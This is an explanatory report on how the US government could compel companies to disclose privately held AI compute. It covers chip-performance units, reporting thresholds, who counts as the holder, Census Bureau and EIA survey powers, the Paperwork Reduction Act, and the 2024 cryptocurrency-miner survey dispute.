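# Government powers to count privately held AI compute, and their legal limits

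## Why governments want a count of AI compute, and what they know now

AI compute is the hardware capacity to train and run artificial intelligence models. Private companies own most of it, so a government that wants to know how much is in its territory has to get the information from them or from the firms that sell them chips, floor space and electricity. Its power to compel disclosure depends on statutes, many older than the AI industry, and on constitutional limits on searches and demands for records.

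An AI chip is a processor built for AI work or widely used for it. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first designed to draw images but also suits the repetitive arithmetic in AI models. Google designs its own alternative, the TPU. A server holds several chips, often eight, and fast links join servers into a cluster so that all the chips can work on one task. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model.

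Most large clusters are in data centres, which are buildings or rooms that house big computer systems. These range from closets to groups of buildings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). Industry analysts call the largest "hyperscale", meaning they have at least 5,000 servers and more than 100 megawatts of power. A hundred megawatts is roughly what 80,000 American households use. A company may run its own data centre, keep its own servers in a building that someone else runs (colocation), or rent capacity over a network from a cloud provider and own no hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that many AI developers rent because the upfront cost of building is so large.

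These arrangements complicate a count because different companies hold different parts of the information. A colocation operator knows how much power a customer's locked cage of servers draws but may not know which chips are inside. A cloud provider knows exactly which chips it has and knows a good deal about who uses them from its billing records.

### What a count is for

Most of the official activity so far concerns electricity. American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of national consumption, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. The laboratory projects a share of 6.7 to 12 percent for 2028, according to *Information is Power* (2026), an advocacy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation. That range is too wide to be much help to a utility deciding whether to build a power plant,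 and if the utility builds for a data centre that never opens, other customers may have to pay. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy made this point to the federal electricity regulator, and argued that continuously tracking which projects enter service, shrink or are cancelled would help assign the costs to the customers responsible.

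Congress has now legislated in this area. The President signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). A month earlier, The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) described a section of the bill that required new reporting on data-centre load. The bill's definition excluded computing equipment that is ancillary to a site with another main purpose, so a car factory with its own computing cluster would probably not have counted. That omission matters little to electricity planners, who need to know megawatts, places and dates but have little need to know the model of chip.

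For export control, the model of chip and the identity of its holder matter a great deal. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get some through. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with significant uncertainty. A national total would not help catch the people responsible. An inspector needs to know, for example, that a particular buyer received 2,000 chips last spring and can produce only 1,400 today. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may lack formal records, so a count built from paperwork could miss the chips an export agency is looking for.

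Defence planners would want to know how much compute the country could call on in an emergency and how far the supply depends on a few firms, as they have long wanted to know about steel and shipyards. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, also surveys defence industries. BIS could answer most of the questions it might have about compute if it knew each company's capacity, and chip serial numbers would add little.

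The most demanding use of a count would be to enforce future limits on AI development. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may one day want such limits. The scheme Barnett discusses would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, and send new chips only to those centres. Officials could enforce it only if they could find the hardware. Barnett argues that they could find most of it today, because relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. But chips are spreading, and wide dispersal might be impossible to undo. Algorithms are also improving. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year, so a cluster too small to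 bother with now might matter later.

That is an argument for counting early and including small holders, but it depends on its premise. Barnett concedes that comprehensive tracking is less useful to a government that accepts lower assurance, for instance by relying on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. Barnett also thinks it is considerably easier to track new chips from the factory than to find those already sold. A government persuaded of the danger might therefore start with sales records and look for old chips later.

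### Census, survey, register and monitoring

The word "count" covers several activities that place very different demands on whoever holds the compute. Suppose a hypothetical drug-design company has 256 AI chips, in 32 servers, in a colocation building in Virginia.

In a census, an agency tries to find out what every holder has on a single date. The company would fill in one form stating that it had 256 chips of a particular model at a particular address on 31 December. Officials would learn nothing about the following week. If they published only totals, the company would have spent an afternoon on the form and told the government a number that its competitors might like to see.

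A statistical survey is repeated, usually every year, and may go to a sample of holders or to every holder above a certain size. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, proposed one in November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported that the form would go to every data centre with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, an estimated 1,400 in all. Each response would take about 8.7 hours, and EIA would publish only aggregates.

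The drug company would probably never receive that form. Its 256 chips draw about 180 kilowatts at 700 watts each. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that servers, networking and cooling double the total, which would still leave the company well under the threshold. The building as a whole might exceed it, but the form would then give one electricity figure for the entire site, without listing the chips separately.

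A register is a standing list. A company would have to enter itself when it bought the chips, and report again if it sold some or moved them to another state. Officials would then have a current record of the company's name, hardware and address. Export inspectors could use this record, but a thief who obtained it could also use it to find the chips. Because the duty to report never lapses, a company can break the law by forgetting to file a form.

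Monitoring requires a different kind of information from a count, because it concerns how chips are used. An agency that knows the company has 256 chips does not know whether they are modelling proteins or training a chatbot. Heim and colleagues, who want cloud providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, distinguish keeping records from verifying what customers do. They judge that providers could probably tell large-scale training from other work, and measure the compute it used, from billing and technical data they largely have access to already. They found that providers could not answer more detailed questions, such as what data went into a model, without direct access to the customer's code and data. For a drug company, that access would include the molecules it hopes to patent. Because this company owns its servers, no cloud provider holds even the billing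 data, and an agency would have to go to the company itself.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also separates counting chips from checking what they are used for. Inspectors with physical access can count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none are removed. To check that the chips are not doing a prohibited training run, one method the paper considers is re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

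An electricity planner could manage with an annual survey, and a defence planner perhaps with a census every few years. A register would better suit export enforcement. Limits on training would need a register first and then monitoring. Holders of compute may be wary of even a modest first count partly because later monitoring would start from the list it produces.

### Who holds the chips

Public information about who owns AI compute comes largely from Epoch AI. It estimates that at the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

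Owners and users are often different firms. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Epoch AI's ownership figures attribute rented chips to the cloud company, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates use by five leading developers. The ownership figures are also of limited use to any one government because they are worldwide and do not assign chips to countries, and American cloud companies commonly build abroad.

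Less is known about who holds AI compute outside the big five. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of compute under "Other" and has no definitive breakdown of it. The most important group is probably the smaller cloud providers that specialise in AI. CoreWeave, the largest, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, and there are dozens more. The next groups are companies that buy chips for their own use, and research organisations such as the US national laboratories. Epoch AI has no category for university departments or people with a card or two at home, who presumably hold little of the capacity but may well be most of the holders. A government could cover most of the world's AI compute by writing to five companies, but to count the last few percent it would have to search for people who are on no existing list.

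Even the figures for the largest companies are inferences. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, then adjusts the shares using each company's reported spending on equipment. It estimates that Google's TPUs are equivalent to almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Sellers also book revenue on delivery, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers, so the estimates can include a chip weeks or months before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI cautions that its work is no substitute for the proprietary research that the industry buys. A government could buy that research too, but it also consists of estimates.

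Officials know hardly more about the buildings. For a pilot study it reported on in 2021, EIA approached 50 facilities and got 9 responses. It tried again in March 2026 with three voluntary pilots, for which it identified 196 companies operating data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around the capital (EIA, 2026). The agency's head, Tristan Abbey, described data centres as a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into" (Reuters, *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*).

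Outside researchers have had to devise their own estimates. A Harvard-led team that published one in November 2026 started with 675 candidate sites from a commercial vendor and confirmed 403 of them using satellite images and building maps. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* describes how the team multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed rate of use, which gave a total of about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The estimate uses no meter readings and covers only the largest class of site.

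An American agency can demand answers to fill these gaps only if a statute gives it the power to do so. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, senators who wanted EIA to survey data centres cited a 1974 act that lets the agency require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". That wording fits questions about a data centre's electricity use well, but questions about its inventory of chips much less well. Any such demand must also comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and so restricts how officials may enter premises or call for private records. In April 2026 EIA wrote that it planned to make a data-centre survey mandatory once the pilots were over. EIA's November notice did not specify whether anyone would have to reply, according to Voltgrid News.

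## What is counted, and who is the holder

Officials who ask a company how much AI compute it holds have to choose a unit and define "holds." They could count chips, add up the arithmetic the chips can do, measure the electricity available to them, or count buildings. The choice matters because a company with a large hall of web servers would rank high by electricity but have no AI chips to report.

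### Units

A chip is the easiest unit to inspect, and its serial number ties it to a sales record. But chips vary widely in speed. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the newer B200 does about 2,250 trillion. A company that replaced 1,000 H100s with 500 B200s would report half as many chips but have somewhat more capacity. The term "one chip" also needs defining, since a B200 is two pieces of silicon in one package.

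Measuring peak operations per second avoids this problem, provided everyone uses the same number format. A chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits, which are less precise. The H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit rate. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high as these, which assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip (a technique known as sparsity). A company could therefore report the same H100 at anywhere from 989 to 3,958 trillion operations per second, depending on which line of the data sheet it copied.

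Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, mostly removes the format problem by multiplying a chip's peak rate by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The rate is measured in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, and each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. The H100's TPP is 15,824 with 16-bit numbers (989 × 16) and 15,832 with 8-bit numbers (1,979 × 8), a difference due only to rounding.

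The method works less well on some newer chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the TPP of Nvidia's B300 at 54,000, against 36,000 for the B200. The higher figure comes from the B300's 4-bit speed of 13,500 trillion operations per second, but the two chips are equally fast at 16 bits.

An H100-equivalent expresses any of these measures as a number of H100s, which is easier to picture but no more exact. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. A B300 equals 2.3 H100s by 16-bit operations per second and 3.4 by TPP.

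All these measures of peak speed leave out memory and the links between chips. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, but it can run larger models because it has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. Scher and colleagues judge that memory matters less than speed, but their draft agreement includes it as a second test. The agreement would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s would exceed the memory limit.

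IT capacity, measured in megawatts, describes the building. It is the power a site can deliver to its computing equipment, excluding cooling. A utility or an engineer can check it without opening a server. But a design figure is the same whether the hall is half empty or full, and whether it holds payment-processing servers or H100s. Knowing that the customer is an AI company does not reveal what equipment is inside, either. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* describes a lease of capacity for work on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer.

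EIA's proposed data-centre survey uses this measure for its threshold. Voltgrid News found no list of questions in the notice, so it is unclear whether EIA will ask what equipment uses the power. EIA's voluntary pilots earlier in the year included "server metrics".

The number of facilities is the least informative count for measuring compute. According to BGR's *How Many Servers Does A Data Center Have?*, a micro data centre may contain about 140 servers and a large hyperscale one a million or more, and companies rarely disclose the number. It is also unclear what counts as one facility. In guidance for chip factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats each building on a campus as a separate facility, but Google intends to run a whole campus of data centres as a single system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026).

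### Four thresholds in H100s

The November 2026 US export rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. At 15,832 TPP per H100, 758 chips are just enough to exceed that threshold, as the National Law Review calculated. (At 15,824, it takes 759.) The White House described a limit of 26.9 million TPP in an earlier rule as roughly 1,700 GPUs, which supports the conversion, since dividing by 15,832 gives 1,699. The threshold applies only to the compute those companies can use, so a data centre with 50,000 H100s could rent those companies 700 and stay below it.

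EIA's threshold is 1 megawatt. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a megawatt could power 98 servers, or 784 chips, at full draw. The number would be lower in practice because storage and network equipment also use power.

In 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from holders of very large clusters. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives the threshold as 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so about 101,000 of them would reach the threshold. But the proposal did not specify a bit length, and at 8 bits about 50,500 would be enough. With B300s it would take 44,000 chips at 16 bits but only 7,400 at 4 bits, so it was unclear whether a company with 20,000 B300s would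 have had to report. The company could have argued that only the formats it trains in should count. BIS expected the rule, which also covered large training runs, to apply to between zero and 15 companies.

The draft agreement sets the lowest of the four thresholds. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,184 and fit in two ordinary servers, which Scher and colleagues priced at about $500,000 in 2025.

| Threshold | Calculation for H100s | H100s needed | B200s needed |
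|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement: more than 16 H100-equivalents | 253,184 ÷ 15,824 | 17 | 8 |
| Export rule: more than 12 million TPP | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 | 758 | 334 |
| EIA survey: 1 megawatt | 98 servers × 8 chips | about 780 | about 580 |
| BIS proposal: more than 10^20 operations per second | 10^20 ÷ 989 trillion | about 101,000 | about 44,000 |

The export and EIA thresholds happen to be almost equal when measured in H100s, but they already differ for newer chips. A rack of 72 B200s draws about 120 kilowatts, so one megawatt powers eight racks, which have the TPP of about 1,300 H100s. A megawatt threshold therefore exempts more compute with each generation of chips unless the agency lowers it. A TPP threshold has the opposite problem because it applies to smaller and smaller purchases. A single eight-chip B200 server would already exceed the draft agreement's limit.

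### Four companies and one set of chips

Suppose a bank buys 1,000 H100s as an investment and leases them to a cloud provider. The cloud provider installs them in a colocation firm's building, operates them, and rents them all to an AI company.

If an agency asks all four companies how many AI chips they have, each can honestly answer 1,000, and the agency will record 4,000. If it asks how many they "own or operate", the bank and the cloud provider will answer and the total will be 2,000. If it asks how many they "own and operate", nobody will report any, because the bank does not operate the chips and the cloud provider does not own them.

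American drafters have tended to define the holder broadly. The 2024 proposal applied to anyone who acquired, developed or came into possession of a large enough cluster. The bank acquired this cluster, the cloud provider possesses it, and the colocation firm, which keeps the servers in its own locked facility, arguably does too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the export rule, requires the "owner, operator" or other party making a transfer to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as covering anyone in possession of the hardware or responsible for it.

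A licensing rule can cover more than one holder of the same chip with little harm, because its aim is to have somebody answerable for every chip. A count needs one reporter for each chip, because an agency that adds the reports together would otherwise count some chips more than once.

Treating the owner as the holder has the advantage that a chip normally has one legal owner at a time. But the owner may be a foreign fund or a company that exists only to hold the lease, and may not know whether the chips are switched on. The colocation firm has premises in the country, but would often lack the information needed to complete the form.

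The renter is the worst choice of holder for a count of hardware, because a cloud provider may rent one chip to several customers in a day, and each could report it. BIS has a test that avoids this double counting. Under an older export control, as BIS now interprets it, a company can be the "primary" remote user of a data centre if it takes more than 50 percent of the compute. No two customers can both pass that test, but if three customers take a third each, the site has no primary user. A change of renter can also change the legal position of chips that have not moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the new rule when the use of their capacity changes.

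That leaves the operator, the company that administers the servers. It can usually produce a list of serial numbers from its management software and knows which chips are working. The best rule for preventing double counting would have the operator report each chip once, by serial number and address, as of a fixed date, and name the owner, the building and any customer with more than half the capacity. The other companies would report no chips, but the colocation firm would list its tenants and the power each one contracts for, so the agency could look for operators that had failed to file. If the operator was out of legal reach, the duty would pass to the owner, and then to the site. In the bank's case, the agency would record 1,000 chips and could still sort them by owner, building or main user.

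The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, had proposed a single registration for large computing sites. In August 2026 it split this into a Computational Load Owner and a Computational Load Operator, with a threshold of 50 megawatts and a separate definition of the site, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). Two registrations help a grid authority that needs to know who is responsible for what, but anyone using them to measure capacity would have to match them by site to avoid counting some sites twice.

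### Linked sites and split holdings

WhiteFibre, which sells GPU capacity, links two data centres 83 kilometres apart and offers them to customers as one cluster. QTS owns the buildings, and a third firm supplies the fibre between them (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The data centres count as two facilities but as one cluster, whose size is the sum of both.

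The export rule treats linked data centers as one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that these are separate sites whose physical or digital connections let them operate as a single pooled resource. The 2024 proposal instead set a numerical threshold, counting machines as part of the same cluster if links of more than 300 gigabits per second joined them, directly or through other machines. A numerical threshold is easier to check, but the proposal's text specified "data center networking", and a company could have argued that 83 kilometres of fibre was something else.

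The definition matters most when a holder wants to stay under a threshold. A cloud provider might rent 1,500 H100s to a Chinese company, split evenly between two foreign sites. Each site's 750 chips come to 11.87 million TPP, just under the export limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 23.7 million and the provider needs a licence. If they are truly separate, it appears not to need one. The customer can then no longer use all 1,500 chips efficiently on one task, because distance adds delays that faster cables cannot remove, but this hardly matters for many smaller tasks.

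EIA's threshold applies to each data centre separately, so a company with ten 900-kilowatt sites could have about 7,000 H100s and never receive a form.

Scher and colleagues try to close the gap with three alternative tests. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second join their servers, or if they work together over any network. The last test covers a holder who puts two servers in each of a hundred buildings and trains one model over slow connections, but an inspector cannot apply it without knowing what the chips are doing. The first test has an odd result in a colocation building, where twenty unrelated tenants with one H100 each would together form a cluster that needs monitoring.

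A census can mostly avoid these arguments by applying its threshold to everything a company and its subsidiaries operate in the country, then asking for a list of sites. Network links between sites would still matter for judging what the chips could train, but a company could not avoid reporting by disconnecting them. The census would also have to stop companies from avoiding the threshold by restructuring. BIS expects exporters to find out who directly or indirectly owns a data centre's customers, and the National Law Review reports that BIS wants to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

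### Stored chips, broken chips and gaming GPUs

A boxed chip has its full TPP but draws no electricity and belongs to no working cluster. A warehouse full of boxed H100s would therefore not meet EIA's threshold or that of the 2024 proposal, which required connected machines. It would meet the draft agreement's threshold, because the chips are in the same place. Export inspectors care about stored chips as much as running ones, and Morgan Lewis' *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance* (2026) advises companies that controls may follow a chip through storage and disposal. Since nobody operates a boxed chip, the duty to report it would have to fall on the owner.

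Broken chips should stay in the count with a note of their condition. If a company could drop them, claiming that a chip had broken would be the easiest way to hide an illegal sale. A company can also overcount if it returns a faulty chip to the manufacturer for a replacement but keeps both on its books. Serial numbers and a record of each return or destruction address both problems. An agency interested in usable capacity could then subtract the broken chips.

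Gaming GPUs are a harder case because they differ from AI chips only in degree. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, a third of an H100's. Scher and colleagues say no clear line separates the two, so they set a limit on total capacity. They chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because private individuals very rarely own that much. But 48 RTX 4090s reach the limit, so a gaming café with 50 of them in one room would need monitoring. An agency could exempt the café by not counting chips with less than, say, half an H100's TPP, but then someone who filled a warehouse with gaming cards to train models would have nothing to declare.

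## Compulsory statistical surveys

A company that ignores a federal statistical agency's form asking how many AI chips it operates risks a penalty only if a statute requires it to answer and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal paperwork, has approved the questions. The Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, and the Energy Information Administration (EIA) both have compulsory powers that might be used to count compute.

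### The economic census

Every five years the Census Bureau takes an economic census, which asks businesses about their sales, payroll and staff. Title 13 of the US Code requires the Commerce Secretary to take censuses "of manufactures, of mineral industries, and of other businesses". The Secretary also "shall determine the inquiries", so Congress does not have to approve each question. That wording does not limit the questions to a subject such as energy, so the bureau could ask how many AI chips of each model a business operated on 31 December without a new statute.

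An owner or manager who "neglects or refuses" to answer commits an offence. Title 13 sets the fine at up to $500, but a later general law on federal fines raises the maximum to $5,000 for an individual. A deliberately false answer can bring a fine of $10,000. These fines are small compared with the price of the hardware (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025), and prosecutions are very rare. Most companies with nothing to hide will probably fill in the form because the law requires it, but a smuggler will not.

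Timing is a bigger problem, because the next economic census covers 2027 and businesses will get their forms in 2028. The census also leaves out households, most government bodies, and colleges and universities. Its questions differ by industry, so if the bureau put the chip question only on the form for hosting and data-processing firms, it would reach cloud providers but miss the drug-design company with 256 chips in a Virginia colocation building. To reach that company, the bureau would have to put at least a yes-or-no question on every form, including those for dentists and hardware shops.

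Annual surveys are quicker. Title 13 lets the bureau run them to gather "annual and other interim current data" on the subjects its censuses cover. In October 2026 the bureau invited 60 days of comment on a revision of its Annual Business Survey, according to a post by Census State Data Centers (2026), a network of state offices that distribute census figures. The comment period ends around 21 December.

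But the penalty for ignoring an annual survey applies only to questions of the kind that a full census has asked, and only after the Commerce Department publishes a finding that the information is needed and is not available elsewhere. Past economic censuses have asked manufacturers what they spent on equipment, and the Census Bureau could argue that a chip count is the same kind of question. A company could reply that reporting a dollar amount is different from listing its chips by model. The bureau could avoid the dispute by asking about chips in the 2027 economic census and moving the question to an annual survey afterwards.

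### EIA's power over energy users

EIA's main compulsory power comes from the Federal Energy Administration Act, passed in 1974 soon after the Arab oil embargo. The act requires anyone who owns or operates premises and is "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption" to make available the information and periodic reports that the agency's head prescribes, as long as these relate to the act's purposes.

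Refusing to answer an EIA survey can cost a company far more than refusing a Census Bureau survey. EIA's older forms listed civil penalties of up to $2,750 a day and larger criminal fines. At that daily rate, which the government has since raised with inflation, a company that refused for a year could owe about $1 million. The government can also ask a court to order the company to answer.

Much of EIA's experience with these powers is on the supply side. It runs ten electric power surveys, some annual, some monthly and one daily, which collect data from companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity, according to a notice from EIA (2025). A data centre is a consumer, so EIA has to show that its consumption is "major", a word the act does not define. EIA would have a good case for a site that draws 1 megawatt around the clock, which is about as much electricity as 800 households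 use. The case is less clear for the drug-design company's 256 chips, which, with their cooling, use about as much as 300 households.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act

Neither agency can penalise anyone for ignoring a new form unless it has followed the Paperwork Reduction Act, a 1980 law that Congress rewrote in 1995. The act applies when an agency asks ten or more people or companies identical questions.

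The agency drafts the form, estimates how many hours it will take to fill in, and publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The public has 60 days to comment. The agency makes any changes, sends the form to OMB and publishes another notice, which gives the public 30 more days to comment directly to OMB. OMB has up to 60 days to decide. It considers whether the agency needs the information for its work and whether the answers will have "practical utility". If OMB approves the form, it issues a control number, valid for up to three years, which the agency prints on the form.

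EIA took a new energy survey of manufacturers through these steps shortly before it turned to data centres. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes* invited the first round of comments. The later notice, in the Federal Register (2026), took comments from 5 May to 4 June and described a form of about 60 questions for 4,500 factories. A version of the survey run every four years has more than 250 questions. EIA estimated that the new form would take 8,484 hours a year in total, or just under two hours for each factory, and promised to collect only the minimum it needed to update its national energy model.

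If an agency skips these steps, it cannot punish people for ignoring its form. Under the act, "no person shall be subject to any penalty" if the form lacks a valid control number, or if the agency fails to tell people that they need not answer a form without one. A company can raise this as a "complete defense" at any time, including in court, even if it did not object when the form arrived. Courts have refused the defence to people who failed to file tax returns, because a statute itself requires them to file. A company that ignored an unapproved chip survey would have a much stronger defence, because its duty to answer would arise only when the agency sent the form.

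An agency might be able to question the five American companies that own 71 percent of the world's AI compute without OMB approval, because they fall below the ten-person minimum. But OMB's regulations presume that questions addressed to "a substantial majority of an industry" involve ten or more people. The five are a small fraction of the firms that run data centres, though they could argue that they are a substantial majority when measured by capacity. An agency would avoid this dispute by getting approval.

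The act also has an emergency procedure, which EIA tried in 2024. OMB can waive the notices for up to 180 days if the agency needs the information sooner and cannot reasonably follow the ordinary steps, for example because delay would probably harm the public or because something unexpected has happened.

### The cryptocurrency-miner survey

Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialised computers that compete to earn new coins and use a great deal of electricity. On 24 January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration asked the Office of Management and Budget for emergency approval of Form EIA-862, the Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities Survey, and received it two days later, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024). The survey, which was compulsory, went to 82 mining companies (Rowe, 2024).

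EIA argued that the survey was urgent because the price of bitcoin had risen by about half in three months, which would attract more mining, while cold weather was already straining the grid. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that filed a brief supporting EIA, said the agency wanted the data to help prevent outages and price spikes "during periods of extreme weather next winter". That explanation makes the emergency harder to defend, because EIA had most of a year before the next winter and the Sierra Club itself said the ordinary process takes several months.

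Riot Platforms, a large mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued the Department of Energy, EIA and OMB on 22 February in the federal court for the Western District of Texas. They complained of "contrived and self-inflicted urgency". According to the environmental law group Earthjustice, the miners also argued that EIA had no lawful authority to collect the information and that handing over proprietary data would do them irreparable harm. The Sierra Club held that EIA already had the authority to demand the data, and that the emergency approval only let it do so sooner.

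Judge Alan Albright ruled the next day, hours before Riot's answers were due. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* blocked the survey for 14 days because the miners were likely to show that EIA's facts did not amount to an emergency. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA, 2024), whose lawyers represented the miners, called the order a win against an "unlawful demand". The ruling was preliminary, the kind a judge makes quickly and on limited evidence, but EIA did not try to get it reversed. The agency suspended the survey voluntarily, and the miners pressed for it to be scrapped.

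On 1 March the two sides settled. EIA withdrew the survey and told Fortune that it hoped to work with mining companies "in the same way we do with other industries" (Fortune, 2024). It also agreed to destroy any answers it had received and to start again with an ordinary notice and 60 days for comment. Baker McKenzie considered the terms very favourable to the miners.

Because the case settled, no court decided whether the 1974 act covers miners. EIA lost on procedure, and an agency that wanted to count AI chips could avoid the same defeat by allowing several months for approval. The emergency procedure also remains available, but an agency using it for a compute census would need to cite something more definite than fast growth, which the industry has been watching for years.

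### From voluntary pilots to Form EIA-872

EIA was more cautious with data centres. Its three pilots in March 2026 used a standing OMB approval for testing questionnaires, which saved months but required the answers to be voluntary. EIA ran web surveys in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It asked each of the 196 companies about at least one data centre in the region. A company with thirty sites could describe only one, so the pilots could not have produced a total even if every company had replied.

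The pilots were meant to find out which questions companies could answer. EIA told Senator Warren in its letter of 9 April that the questions covered annual electricity use, on-site generators, floor area, cooling and servers, and that each data centre would get only some of them. The agency expected to finish pilots in at least three more states by the end of September. After that, it planned "to develop a mandatory survey" under the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure.

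On 27 November 2026, EIA published the notice for its Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872), which has a 1-megawatt threshold. According to Voltgrid News, EIA expects the 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, and values that time at $1,158,268, or about $830 each. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and EIA intends to run the survey later that year, asking about 2026.

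A data centre for this purpose is a separate building, or a clearly marked-off part of one, that houses IT equipment, together with its power and cooling systems. A campus of several buildings with shared power and cooling must also report, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). This makes the threshold harder to avoid. If a campus counts as a whole, a company with ten 900-kilowatt buildings on one shared system would have to file, but it would not have to if the buildings were in ten different towns.

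The notice does not specify whether anyone will have to answer, despite the plan in the April letter. EIA will have to decide before it surveys anyone, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to tell respondents whether they must answer. EIA has precedents for both choices, since it requires electricity companies to report but makes its long-running survey of commercial buildings voluntary for their owners and managers.

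Whether the survey is compulsory will make a large difference to the result. In EIA's earlier pilot, 9 of 50 facilities replied. The same rate among 1,400 data centres would give about 250 responses, and EIA would have to guess whether the other 1,150 were similar. Compulsion would give companies' lawyers a reason to make time for the form, though some companies would still not return it.

If EIA makes few changes after the comment period and moves at once, it could have a control number by late March 2027. If someone suing over this survey repeats the miners' claim about authority, EIA will be better placed to answer it because it will have followed the usual steps and tested its questions first.

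### Adding questions about chips

The notice lists no questions, so EIA may already intend to ask about servers. Anyone who wants chip counts can propose them before 26 January. EIA could then add a short table to the form, with one row for each model of AI chip and a column for the number installed on 31 December. It would need to revise its estimate of the hours needed to complete the form and send the new version to OMB with the second notice. If EIA added the table after the form had its control number, it would need OMB's approval again, because an agency cannot make a substantive change to an approved form by itself.

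A company that runs its own servers might fill in the table in an hour with its management software. A colocation firm often could not fill it in, so EIA would have to question the firm's customers. But the 1974 act would oblige those customers to answer only if they too were engaged in major energy consumption, and many small ones probably would not be.

A company that did not want to answer could argue that an energy statute does not cover its inventory of computer chips. The 1974 act covers information relating to its own purposes, and EIA's notices call its surveys part of a "comprehensive energy data program". Export enforcement and limits on AI training are not energy purposes. The company could add that Congress has just dealt with data-centre reporting differently, in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. According to 商傳媒, that act requires EIA to revise Form 861, an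 existing survey of electricity companies, to cover computing sites. Those companies would report their sales to data centres separately, as *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) explained before the bill became law.

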